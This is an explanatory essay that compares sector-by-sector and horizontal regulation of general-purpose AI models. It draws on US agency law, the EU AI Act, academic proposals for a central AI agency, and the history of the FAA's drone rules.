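# Sector agencies or one horizontal regime for general-purpose AI

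## Sector agencies, horizontal rules and general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The same model might draft a bank's letter refusing a loan, tell someone whether two medicines are safe to take together, and write a pupil's school report. Governments already oversee lending, medicine and schooling, mostly through separate bodies working under separate laws. They can let each body regulate AI in its own field, or they can pass rules for AI that apply wherever people use it.

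Two of those three tasks are already ordinary. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and users in the United States can now let the chatbot draw on their medical records, including their medications. For schools, Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* cites earlier research in which six in ten US teachers used AI for their work. In their own Gallup survey of 2,069 public-school teachers in early 2026, only 18% had received any formal guidance on using AI for work, and 58% had received none on using it for grading and feedback. The loan letter is more of an illustration. In the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), representatives of one large bank said invented output was a key reason banks avoid generative AI in loan decisions.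 Banks were already using other kinds of AI for credit decisions at that time.

The loan letter falls under the most exact law of the three. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer credit and similar products, explained this duty to lenders that use AI in *Circular 2023-03* (2023). It has since archived the circular, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

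### Where an agency's powers come from

A sector agency is a public body whose legal powers cover one field, such as aviation, medicines or banking. In the United States, Congress creates the agency by statute, assigns its functions and funds them. The purposes and powers in that statute are the agency's mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's summary that agencies are "creatures of statute" and "possess only the authority that Congress has ..." Courts can invalidate an action that goes beyond the statute, and they have also ordered agencies to carry out neglected duties.

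The limits of a sector agency's powers can look odd from outside. The Federal Power Commission, a US energy regulator of the last century, licensed hydroelectric plants. The Chemehuevi Tribe and others wanted it to license thermal power plants too, which also take river water, for cooling. In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Commission had no such power, which was how the Commission itself had always read its statute. A bank supervisor is in much the same position with a general-purpose model. If it learns that the model behind a lending tool also gives dangerous advice about medicines, it can do nothing about the advice.

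A president cannot simply assign the regulation of general-purpose AI to whichever agency seems best placed. The Justice Department's legal office takes the view that moving a bureau's statutory duties from one Cabinet department to another requires an act of Congress, and money Congress has appropriated for one body's function generally cannot go to another body. There is still some flexibility. Statutes often use broad words, presidents set enforcement priorities, and the Congressional Research Service cautions that some agency actions have survived without specific authorisation because Congress had long tolerated them.

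Old mandates also cover more new technology than one might expect. Most of the US financial regulators that GAO interviewed thought their existing powers were generally sufficient for AI, because lending law applies whether a lender makes decisions by hand or with a model.

### What makes a rule horizontal

A horizontal rule applies to AI in whatever field people use it, whereas a lending law applies to lending regardless of the tools used. In *Lessons From the World’s Two Experiments in AI Governance*, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) describe the horizontal approach as one comprehensive regulation covering the many effects of AI, and the "vertical" approach as separate regulations for different applications or types of AI. Their examples are the European Union's AI Act, which leans horizontal, and China's early algorithm rules, which lean vertical, though they say neither is purely one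 or the other.

"Vertical" does not always mean "by sector". China's rule on recommendation algorithms is limited to one type of technology but applies across several industries, covering the spread of information, the setting of prices and the dispatch of delivery drivers. China's vertical system also includes a horizontal tool, a single registry in which developers must enter their algorithms under more than one of its vertical rules.

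A horizontal rule applies across sectors, but different agencies can enforce it. A country could pass one AI law and have its bank supervisor enforce it in banks and its medicines agency enforce it in clinics. The EU AI Act relies on both national authorities and the European Commission for enforcement. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, writing while the Act was still a draft, warned that these enforcers might interpret the law differently and vary in their capacity to apply it. A horizontal law can also have exemptions, such as the Act's exclusion of AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

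### From the model to the person

The most widely quoted definition of a general-purpose AI model is in *Article 3*, point 63, of the EU AI Act. It covers a model that shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however its maker brings it to market, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. Models still in research or prototyping are not covered until their makers put them on the market. The words "significant" and "competently" leave room for argument about borderline models.

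The definition also mentions training with large amounts of data by self-supervision, a method in which the correct answers come from the data itself. For a language model, trainers hide words in ordinary text and the model learns to fill them in. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, treat this as the most important feature because it gives the model an internal representation of language that is useful for tasks it wasn't trained on. A task-specific model, by contrast, learns one job from examples with known outcomes, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Its makers usually build another model for a new job, whereas a company can fine-tune a general-purpose model, meaning train it a little further for some purpose, without knowing how the original developer made it.

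Recital 97 of the EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, and the European Commission counts a user interface among the components of a system. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is a model, and ChatGPT is a system through which people use it. Lawyers and policy writers therefore speak of a model layer (the model itself) and an application layer (the products and uses that people build on it). A rule can apply to either layer, and people disagree about which one it should apply to.

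Four parties are involved between the training of a model and its effect on someone's life. The developer trains the model and makes it available. The product builder puts the model into software for some purpose. The deployer, such as a bank or a school, uses that software in its own work, and the affected person experiences the consequences. The Act uses "provider" for both the developer and the product builder, and "downstream provider" for a company that integrates a model into a system.

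| | Loan refusal | Medication answer | School report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI company | AI company | AI company |
| Product builder | Maker of lending software | The AI company again, with its own chatbot | Maker of school software |
| Deployer | Bank | None, if someone asks at home | School |
| Affected person | Loan applicant | Person taking the medicine | Pupil |

The empty place in the medication column matters because an agency that works by supervising clinics and pharmacists has nobody to supervise when someone asks a chatbot about a prescription at home. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so there is no clinic or pharmacist between that person and the AI company.

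Real chains are longer and more complicated than those in the table. Wang and colleagues add suppliers of data and computing power, hosting services, and companies that adapt a model for others. One firm can have several roles, and roles can change. Under the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider. With task-specific AI, developer and deployer often worked together and both knew what the system was for, but the developer of a general-purpose model may be unable to foresee most of its uses. Once another company has fine-tuned the model and built it into a larger product, a court may struggle to work out whose part of the product caused the harm. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since a few of them control the components everyone else depends on.

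### Gaps, overlaps and ways around

A gap is a harm or an actor that no agency has both the power and the duty to deal with. US credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, increasingly rely on outside technology companies for AI. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) has the duty to keep credit unions sound, but unlike the bank regulators it has no power to examine those companies. According to American Banker's *Oversight or overreach?*, its earlier power to do so expired at the end of 2001. GAO suggested in 2015 and again in 2025 that Congress consider granting the power. A bill now in the House, the *Strengthening Oversight for the Financial Sector Act of 2026*, would rewrite the rules on examining credit unions' suppliers. It would also give new powers over suppliers to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has the same gap in its authority, according to FedScoop's *Financial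 regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*.

Overlap occurs when two or more agencies have power over the same matter. For example, if a national bank with more than $10 billion in assets uses AI to decide on loans, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, can examine whether the model endangers the bank, and the CFPB can examine whether the model breaks consumer credit law.

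Forum shopping means arranging a business or product to fall under a preferred regulator, or under none. A US bank with a state charter can choose to join the Federal Reserve System, which then supervises it. Otherwise, its federal supervisor is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Joining is forum shopping only if the bank does it to get gentler examiners, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether that was the reason.

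Preemption is the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state or local law. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court made clear that an agency can preempt state law only within its own mandate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, had changed how telephone companies write off the cost of their equipment. It ruled that its method overrode the states' methods, even where states were setting prices for calls inside their own borders. State regulators objected and won, because Congress had expressly denied the FCC power over service within a state. The companies argued that a single federal rule was justified because nearly all the equipment carried both local and interstate calls, but the Court rejected that argument. The case suggests that a shared technology does not by itself lead to a single regulator.

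Soft law is guidance, codes and standards that are not legally binding in themselves. One example is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government standards body, which sets out good practice for organisations that build or use AI. Soft law can still have some influence. GAO, for instance, used the framework to assess the bank regulators' own guidance on models. Much AI governance is soft law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, and found only 22% of the relevant provisions in binding law.

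### Four questions for any arrangement

Regulators had to divide responsibility for drones, genetically engineered crops and bank charters before they had to do so for AI. Four questions show how well such a division works: whom the rules cover, whether the regulated party can choose or avoid its regulator, whether the regulator understands both the model and its use, and how quickly rules arrive.

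A sector agency typically covers the firms or products that its statute lists, so a banking regulator covers a bank but may not cover the bank's AI supplier. The EU AI Act instead defines its coverage by AI system or model. Its scope article, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as amended to July 2026, covers providers anywhere in the world that put systems or models on the EU market, and foreign deployers whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

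Under sector agencies, companies may be tempted to avoid rules by presenting a product as belonging to a different field. A horizontal law removes the boundaries between fields but keeps others, including the territorial one. Wang and colleagues point to an argument that companies will exploit the AI Act's geographical scope to serve customers in the EU while avoiding the Act's requirements.

Overseeing general-purpose AI takes expertise in both the sector and the model, and one agency seldom has both. NCUA knows credit unions, but its guidance on models, last updated in 2016, covers only models of interest-rate risk. In March 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation to broaden that guidance as open. Knowledge of the model is not enough either. Wang and colleagues argue that scores on general capability tests often have only a tenuous connection with how a model performs a real task in a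 real institution. Schwab and colleagues, by contrast, argue that training fixes a model's capabilities and every product inherits them, so a regulator looking at any single application will not see them all.

Whether a regime is sectoral or horizontal is a poor guide to how quickly it can act. An existing law such as the credit statute applies to a new tool on the day a lender adopts it. A US agency making a new binding rule normally goes through notice and comment, publishing a proposal and taking public comments before it settles the final text. Meanwhile, an agency with the power to do so may grant a waiver or exemption, which permits, case by case, what the general rule forbids. A horizontal statute can settle many fields at once, but O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan doubt that it will hold up unless the legislature can keep amending it. Agency rules may not last either, because the next administration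 can undo them. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan give the example of the requirement to explain credit decisions made with algorithms, on which US policy had already reversed once between the Trump and Biden administrations.

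## The arguments for regulating the model and for regulating its uses

Regulators built most of their tools for regulating AI around task-specific systems. Wang and colleagues think those tools suited such systems because the systems raised similar concerns across fields, and that this reason no longer holds. For example, a model that scores job applicants and one that scores would-be tenants both help someone make a decision about a person. Both raise concerns about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can sensibly cover both. Colorado followed this pattern in a 2024 law that sets duties for developers of "high-risk" systems in many fields.

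A general-purpose model can help a landlord choose a tenant, but it can also write a bedtime story, draft a contract and repair a computer program. The story may be unsuitable for children, the contract may rest on invented law, and the program may have a security hole. Wang and colleagues see no single aim that a regulator could pursue across all these uses. They recommend that regulators generally write rules for uses and their consequences, and regulate the technology itself only as a last resort.

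### Why rules on models might be shallow

All the uses of a model have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the amount of computation used to train it. Rules on models therefore tend to rest on those properties, and Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". For example, a regulator can fairly easily check whether training a model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But a rule that applied only above that threshold would exclude a small model that churns out misinformation, and it might include a large one that only simulates the climate. The threshold would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

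Companies can also design around a technical rule. The European Union's legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, which joins pieces of DNA in the laboratory. Seed producers responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which produced commercially useful crops that may be no safer. Wang and colleagues take this as a warning about technical rules in general. It is a good example, but a company can also get around a rule on uses by describing its product as meant for some other use.

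General-purpose models are also harder to test. The developer of a loan model can hold back some old loans during training and then check whether the model predicts which borrowers repaid. Anyone with the same data can repeat the check, and it covers the only job the model will do. A general-purpose model has no single job, so evaluators give it collections of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. The same model may behave quite differently once a company has fine-tuned it or worded its prompts differently. For this reason Wang and colleagues criticise S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They doubt that anyone can do this reliably without knowing how people will use the model.

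General-purpose models also affect areas of law that loan models hardly touched. People can use them to copy protected works, to imitate a relative's voice in a fraud, and perhaps to get help with a biological weapon. Copyright lawyers argue over originality and fair use, while biosecurity officials follow the precautionary principle, acting before they are certain of the danger. A single AI policy would have to suit both, and Wang and colleagues fear that its makers would overlook the experts in each subject.

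The last of their four differences is the long chain of companies between the developer and the affected person. Courts usually limit liability to harms the defendant could have foreseen, and they are reluctant to blame the maker of a general tool for what its users do. Nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes people plan by phone. This difference supports rules on uses much less than the other three do. Many AI developers, unlike telephone makers, keep control of the product after release, so an agency that wants the same fault corrected in a thousand products might do best to approach the one company whose model they all use.

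The case for regulating uses depends on the setting accounting for most of the harm and, less obviously, on some agency overseeing that setting. Wang and colleagues point out that sector rules already exist for the uses they list, but the example of someone at home asking a chatbot about a prescription suggests that a field's rules do not necessarily cover everyone who acts in it.

### What no single use reveals

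Schwab and colleagues, by contrast, argue that training fixes a model's capabilities and that every product built on the model inherits them. Suppose a model can give expert help to someone who wants to make a virus more contagious. A bank that uses the model to write letters will never learn this, and neither will the bank's supervisor, because nobody asks a lending assistant about viruses. A school inspector won't learn it either. Only someone who examines the model itself for that danger is likely to find out.

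Timing strengthens the argument for regulating the model. A regulator of uses tends to act after a use has hurt someone. That is tolerable when a bank explains a loan refusal badly, because the bank can correct the mistake, but it is too late to help in an epidemic. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody can recall them once other people have copied them.

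Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They would allow rules based on technical properties when rules on uses are impractical for the risk in question, when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. Their model case is nuclear safety, where assigning fault after a meltdown would be too late. In AI they point to biological weapons, and also to sexual images of real people, where a rule could require image generators to block such output. The two sides therefore differ mostly over how many of AI's harms resemble an epidemic rather than a loan decision.

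The claim that training "fixes" capabilities is slightly too strong. If another company can add a dangerous ability by fine-tuning, or remove a safeguard, even a careful examiner who tested the original model will have missed the problem.

A dangerous ability is also several steps away from an attack. Wang and colleagues call this sequence of steps the risk chain, and their third recommendation is that regulators look at all of it. Someone who intends to make a biological weapon has to turn an idea into a genetic sequence and the sequence into a live organism, then grow, test and spread it. This takes materials, equipment and skill, and governments can screen orders for biological materials and license the researchers who handle them. Regulators should therefore identify the barriers at each step, work out which existing laws rely on them, and ask whether AI weakens them.

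For biology, they answer that AI may lower the knowledge barriers while the physical ones probably stay in place. But they also raise the possibility that a model could find a way to make a weapon from ordinary, uncontrolled materials. If the physical barriers hold, governments can get much of the protection they want by supervising laboratories and suppliers. If they don't, the model may be the last good place to intervene. The argument for regulating models therefore requires that an examiner can find a dangerous ability before release, and that no later step offers an equally good chance to stop the harm.

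### Where to put the engineers

Both kinds of rule need officials who understand the technology, and agencies have run short of them before. After Toyota customers complained that their cars had sped up unexpectedly, Congress told the US Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The department's car-safety agency lacked the expertise to analyze the software, so it asked NASA engineers to do it, and they cleared the software in February 2011. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014) argues that this would be a poor way to handle such problems once robots became common.

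Calo's proposed commission would consist of a handful of engineers working with lawyers and policy experts. It would advise the transport department on driverless cars, the securities regulator on high-speed trading and the medicines agency on surgical robots. It would not write or enforce rules, at least at first. Calo wanted to prevent mistakes like Nevada's 2011 law, which defined "autonomous vehicles" so broadly that it would have burdened ordinary cars that had automatic crash avoidance. The state had to repeal it and start again. He granted that existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology could give similar advice, but he preferred a new body with its own mandate. The institute now gives some of this advice through its voluntary AI framework.

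Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed far stronger regulation. An agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. For example, it might require a self-driving system to be as safe per mile as a typical vehicle driven in 2012, and could approve it only for highways. Tutt argued that one agency could "pool top talent" better than fifty states or ten agencies. Separate agencies might regulate the same algorithm differently in a car and in a drone, and what one learned would not readily reach the others.

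Tutt also worried about agencies' motivation, and borrowed an argument that Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren had made for a consumer finance agency. Before the CFPB existed, they said, the bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little interest in doing so, while the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had the interest but lacked the authority. Tutt expected the same with AI, because each safety agency would have authority over only a small part of it.

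A drug company applies for approval of a particular use, and Tutt likewise wanted proof that an algorithm was safe "for its intended use". His proposal fits driving software much better than a chatbot, because nobody can list all the intended uses of a general-purpose model. An agency could approve the model for everything, which brings back the problem of shallow rules, or approve one use at a time, which would mean doing much the same work as the sector agencies.

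The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* adds that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Tutt had conceded the risk of capture, but thought that incoherence and inaction were more likely if power stayed divided. Both he and Calo assume that knowledge of AI is scarce and carries over from one field to another. If an engineer who understands driving software can tell a hospital regulator little about a chatbot, bringing all the engineers into one agency would help less than Tutt and Calo hoped.

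### An invented example: thirty reports and no inquiry

Ten agencies might each oversee one field and open an inquiry when they receive five reports of trouble with AI in a quarter. Suppose the developer of a popular model then releases an update that sometimes drops the word "not" when summarising long documents. A hospital's summary now says that a patient must take aspirin, and a bank's says that a customer must repay early. If three people in each field report a mistake that quarter, the agencies receive thirty reports of the same fault, but none of them opens an inquiry.

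A single office with the same threshold would have received six times as many reports as it needed. This is the sort of failure Tutt had in mind. The example is a little too neat, though, because real reports would not fall exactly three to a field. If they arrive independently and at random, with an average of three per agency, each agency has about an 18% chance of receiving five or more. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 87%, so some agency would probably notice something.

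Separate agencies do much worse with a rarer fault. If ten agencies each receive one report on average, the chance that any of them reaches the five needed to open an inquiry is under 4%. A single office that collects all the reports would reach five about 97% of the time. Even if a health agency opened an inquiry, it would see five bad summaries from hospitals and might well blame the maker of the hospital software rather than the model.

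The agencies could lower their thresholds to three, but then they would open ten inquiries into one fault, and many more where there was no fault. Sharing reports would take less work, but it would help only if each report named the underlying model. Otherwise, no one could tell that complaints about aspirin, mortgages and exam results had the same source. (A single office would need that information too.) Agencies also can't be relied on to share reports voluntarily. The average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, but many such laws do not require the agencies to coordinate, and most joint policymaking is voluntary. So the example is an argument against separate regulators only if they do not share their reports.

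### When overlap helps

The ten agencies in the example had neighbouring fields, and no two were responsible for the same thing. Giving two agencies the same job can be useful because the second may catch what the first misses. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) compares this to putting more than one engine on a jumbo jet. It works best when the agencies' mistakes are unrelated. If each agency misses a dangerous model one time in five, and they judge independently, both will miss it only one time in twenty-five. If both just read the developer's own safety report, they will tend to miss the same things, and the second agency will add very little.

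When agencies' responsibilities overlap, officials may do less because they expect someone else to do the work, and legislators may be unable to tell who was responsible when something goes wrong. Gersen describes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which duplication gives legislators policies closer to what they want when the agencies' aims are far from the legislators' own. When the aims are already close, the agencies rely on each other to do the work, and duplication makes the results worse. Overlap also makes capture more expensive for an industry, which must capture several agencies instead of one. Gersen calls gaps between agencies "underlap" and notes that scholars have studied them relatively little.

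Fifteen federal agencies share responsibility for American food safety. The FDA sets standards for most foods, while the Department of Agriculture covers meat, poultry and processed egg products. GAO found in 2008 that this arrangement led to inconsistent oversight and poor coordination. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) mostly oppose merging such agencies into one. They argue that Congress can rarely manage a merger, partly because its committees guard their authority over particular agencies, and that a merger may also lose useful differences in expertise. They prefer that agencies consult one another, sign formal agreements and write joint rules.

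This relies on the agencies having some reason to cooperate, and Freeman and Rossi look mainly to the president to supply one. In a short reply, Biber (2012) treats the choice between combining decisions and splitting them up as a permanent question. That seems right, but for AI, overlap looks most promising between regulators that use different methods. An office that examines models and an agency that inspects hospitals would study the same chatbot in different ways, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

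### A second invented example: the model that passes

A central government evaluator with plenty of engineers might give a new model 2,000 medical questions before release. The model could answer 98% of them correctly and pass, yet recommend the ordinary dose of a certain medicine for patients on dialysis, a dose too high for them.

If one in every 10,000 medical questions concerns such a patient, and the evaluator has drawn the 2,000 test questions at random from ordinary use, there is about an 82% chance that none of them does. If one does, a wrong answer lowers the score by 0.05 percentage points, and the model still passes. Once clinics send the model a million questions a month, about 100 of those will concern patients at risk.

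The evaluator would need to ask about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one about such a patient. A kidney specialist would have thought of dialysis immediately and could have exposed the fault with a few dozen questions. The evaluator had plenty of engineers but didn't know which rare cases mattered. Its failure is an argument for sector expertise if the evaluator cannot bring in that expertise before it runs the test.

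A medical agency would do better only if it had both power over the chatbot and a reason to look. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) suggests that developers of medical algorithms disclose more about their products, so that hospitals, other care providers and insurers can evaluate them in everyday use and add to the FDA's own review. In the example, a hospital pharmacist might be the first to notice the overdoses. The medical agency could then warn other hospitals, but it would also have to tell the evaluator and the developer, because a warning to hospitals would not protect a patient who consults the same model through another company's app.

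In February 2023, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan compared the European and Chinese approaches and concluded that neither was fully sufficient on its own. They wrote that horizontal rules can reduce the gaps that appear when overstretched sector regulators lack the capacity to consider a new technology. Vertical rules can address a specific harm without having to suit every other use of AI, but agencies that fail to build common tools will each have to reinvent them.

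Their comparison was mainly about applications, however, and is now dated. The draft EU AI Act they described treated chatbots as a "limited risk" use with only transparency requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the number of people who now ask chatbots about their health. Their warning that sector regulators will be "outmatched" by the companies they are supposed to constrain if they get new AI rules to enforce without the necessary money and technical staff is less dated.

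## How the US aviation regulator wrote drone rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had an easier start with drones than any agency will have with general-purpose AI, because drones fly in airspace the FAA already managed and Congress ordered it to accommodate them. The FAA still took more than four years to issue a general rule for small drones. Its rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight is still unfinished more than five years after work on it began.

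### From one foam aircraft to 5,000 exemptions

In February 2012 Congress passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which required the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, to bring civilian drones safely into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. Section 332 called for a plan and a rule for small drones, and Section 333 let the department approve particular drones before that rule was ready. Section 336, however, barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft that people flew for fun within a hobby organisation's safety guidelines. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the agency's work since 2012 as a "phased, incremental approach".

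Meanwhile, it was unclear whether the existing flight rules covered drones. The FAA thought they did, and in a 2007 policy notice it had declared that commercial drone flights needed its approval. It had never put that notice through public comment. In October 2011 Raphael Pirker was paid to film the University of Virginia's campus from a small foam drone, and the FAA later sought a $10,000 penalty for careless or reckless flying.

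An administrative law judge dismissed the case in March 2014. He reasoned that the FAA had for decades left model aircraft to voluntary guidance, and that if everything that flew counted as an "aircraft", the flight rules would apply to a paper plane. The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA penalties. In November 2014 the Board reversed the decision because Congress had defined an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air". Pirker settled two months later for $1,100 without admitting wrongdoing.

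A broad old definition gave the FAA power over drones as soon as people began to fly them, much as lending law applied at once to credit decisions made with AI. The FAA could punish reckless flying, but until it issued a general rule, a photographer or a farmer had to apply for an exemption under Section 333 to fly legally.

The FAA granted the first of these exemptions to six film and television companies in September 2014. Each applicant had to explain what it wanted to fly and how it would keep people safe. The FAA also attached conditions, including that the person at the controls hold a licence to fly manned aircraft, so even a wedding photographer using a three-pound drone needed one. The FAA granted more than 5,000 exemptions in two years. From the spring of 2015 it approved many of them in summary form, when they resembled others it had already granted. By then the exemptions amounted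 to a general rule, although each operator still had to apply.

### What Part 107 allowed

The general rule, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, took effect on 29 August 2016, eleven months after Congress's deadline for fully integrating civilian drones into the national airspace. It covers drones under 55 pounds. Pilots take a written test on airspace and safety instead of a flying exam, and the drone needs no airworthiness certificate. In return, the pilot must keep the drone in sight, generally stay below 400 feet, and give way to all other aircraft.

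| Kind of flight | Part 107 in 2016 | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| By day, in the pilot's sight | Allowed | Allowed |
| At night | Waiver | Allowed since 2021, with lights and training |
| Over people not taking part | Waiver | Allowed since 2021 for some drones and settings |
| Beyond the pilot's sight | Waiver | Waiver, until a new rule takes effect |
| Carrying other people's goods for pay, beyond sight | No waiver available | Needs an air carrier certificate and exemptions |

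Part 107 mostly regulates how drones are used, as Wang and colleagues recommend for AI. Its main technical threshold is the drone's weight, which predicts danger better than the amount of computation does for an AI model, because a heavier drone hits harder.

### The hobbyists Congress had left out

Under Section 336, the FAA could regulate a drone used to film a wedding for money but could not make new rules for the same drone flown for pleasure, although both were equally dangerous to a passing helicopter. In December 2015, expecting many people to get drones for Christmas, the FAA tried to narrow this gap by requiring hobbyists to register any drone heavier than 0.55 pounds, for a $5 fee.

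John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued over the registration rule. The FAA argued that it was only enforcing an old duty to register all aircraft, but it had never applied that duty to models before. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (May 2017), a federal appeals court held that Section 336 forbade the rule. The judges said that Congress would have to change the law to allow registration, but did not call registration a bad idea. Congress restored registration in December 2017 as part of a defence act and repealed Section 336 in October 2018.

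The FAA could then apply its next rule, Remote ID, to nearly everyone. The rule, issued in January 2021 and enforced from March 2024, requires most drones to broadcast their identity, their position and the location of the pilot or take-off point by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Police can use the signal to find whoever is flying a drone, but Remote ID was not designed to prevent collisions. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) cites a study that found some beacons meeting the FAA's standards reach only a fraction as far as others. Drone companies also told GAO that a short-range broadcast cannot supply the live, networked data that advanced flights need.

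The rules still depend on who is flying. Police and fire services may use the FAA's general flight rules instead of Part 107, and hobbyists have a statutory exception. An operator therefore has some choice of rules, or at least a reason to describe a flight as recreational, but the FAA administers all the rules.

### Five years on one more rule

A pilot who has to keep a drone in sight cannot send it across a town with a parcel or along fifty miles of power line. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics to change if such flights become routine, and argues that US leadership in autonomous aviation depends on getting the safety design right. The Part 108 rule would make these flights routine.

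The FAA set up an advisory committee in June 2021 with members from the aviation industry and public interest groups. The committee reported in March 2022 with 70 recommendations. In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to publish a proposal, then 16 months to issue the final rule. The agency missed the first deadline, 16 September 2024. An executive order by President Trump in June 2025 set new deadlines of 6 July 2025 for the proposal and 1 February 2026 for the final rule. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, about a month after the new deadline.

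Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication to issue the final rule, so publishing the proposal late also pushed back the final rule's deadline. Had the proposal come out on time, the final rule would have been due in January 2026. Instead, the FAA reopened public comments that month on the hardest question, which aircraft should give way to which. On 10 July 2026, the draft final rule went to the White House office that reviews major regulations. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it was still there on 3 December. The legal deadline is 7 December 2026.

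Meanwhile, the FAA ran trials with local partners from 2017 to 2020 and then a second programme, BEYOND, whose first phase ended in 2025. Daleo (2026), in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, describes the second phase, which covers flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. In north Texas, delivery companies fly under waivers while they and the FAA collect data on how several operators can share airspace. The FAA says it learned there that the companies can run much of a drone traffic system themselves, and it used that finding in the proposed rule.

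### Who gives way to whom

Pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window, and a drone pilot under Part 107 does much the same from the ground. When the drone is out of sight, the operator needs another way to detect nearby aircraft, usually a radio system called ADS-B. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their position, altitude and speed at least once a second. A drone operator with ADS-B In can receive these broadcasts from a few miles away and steer clear. Most of the waivers that the FAA has granted for flights beyond the pilot's sight rely on this method.

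ADS-B In cannot detect aircraft that don't broadcast. US rules require ADS-B Out mainly in busy or high airspace, so gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may fly without it, often at the heights drones use. Some police and military flights switch it off for security, and Congress has forbidden the FAA to require it on certain military aircraft, such as fighters. Hills can also block the signal.

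The FAA generally prohibits drones from broadcasting as manned aircraft do, because the expected number of drones could saturate the frequencies those aircraft depend on. Someone who knew a lot about software and little about aviation might well have proposed such broadcasts as the obvious remedy.

The advisory committee instead wanted to change the right-of-way rules so that manned aircraft that did not broadcast would have to yield to drones. The FAA objected that this overlooked the limits on some low-flying aircraft and on police and defence flights with their transmitters off. The hang-gliding association also told the agency that its members could not give way to small, fast drones they could hardly see.

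The FAA's August 2025 proposal nevertheless contained a version of the same idea. A drone that broadcasts its position would have the right of way over a manned aircraft that does not. Ryan lists the exceptions, which cover aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. A glider pilot could keep the right of way by carrying a cheap portable transmitter, and the FAA plans to write the requirements for these devices.

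That device may be hard to supply. The FAA once wrote standards for a similar beacon, but no manufacturer has produced one, partly because of development costs. When the FAA tested portable ADS-B units in 2024, the signal weakened depending on where the pilot mounted the unit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and the losses could multiply. Portable ADS-B units also need approval from the Federal Communications Commission, so even here the FAA cannot act entirely alone.

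Pilots' groups would rather put the burden on the drones. They want each operator to add a second means of detection, such as cameras, microphones or ground radar, that can find aircraft that are not broadcasting. The FAA also sees an advantage in this, since a second sensor would still work if someone jammed GPS. Drone companies reply that extra equipment makes drones heavier, which makes collisions worse. Cameras also confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move.

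Aviation experts contributed a good deal to this dispute. They knew, for example, who flies low without a transmitter and why the radio frequencies cannot support a million more transmitters. But their expertise cannot settle whether a hang-glider pilot should buy a device so that a delivery company can fly a lighter drone. That question is about who should bear the cost of a new technology, and engineers have no special authority on it.

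### A thousand waivers and five collisions

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Its officials told GAO that each waiver takes a lot of work because there are no common standards for detect-and-avoid equipment and staff have to judge every application separately. They also said they had put their limited resources into waivers and the Part 108 rule, and so had not planned in detail how drones and other aircraft would eventually communicate. Granting waivers had therefore taken some of the effort that could have gone into standards to make waivers easier or unnecessary.

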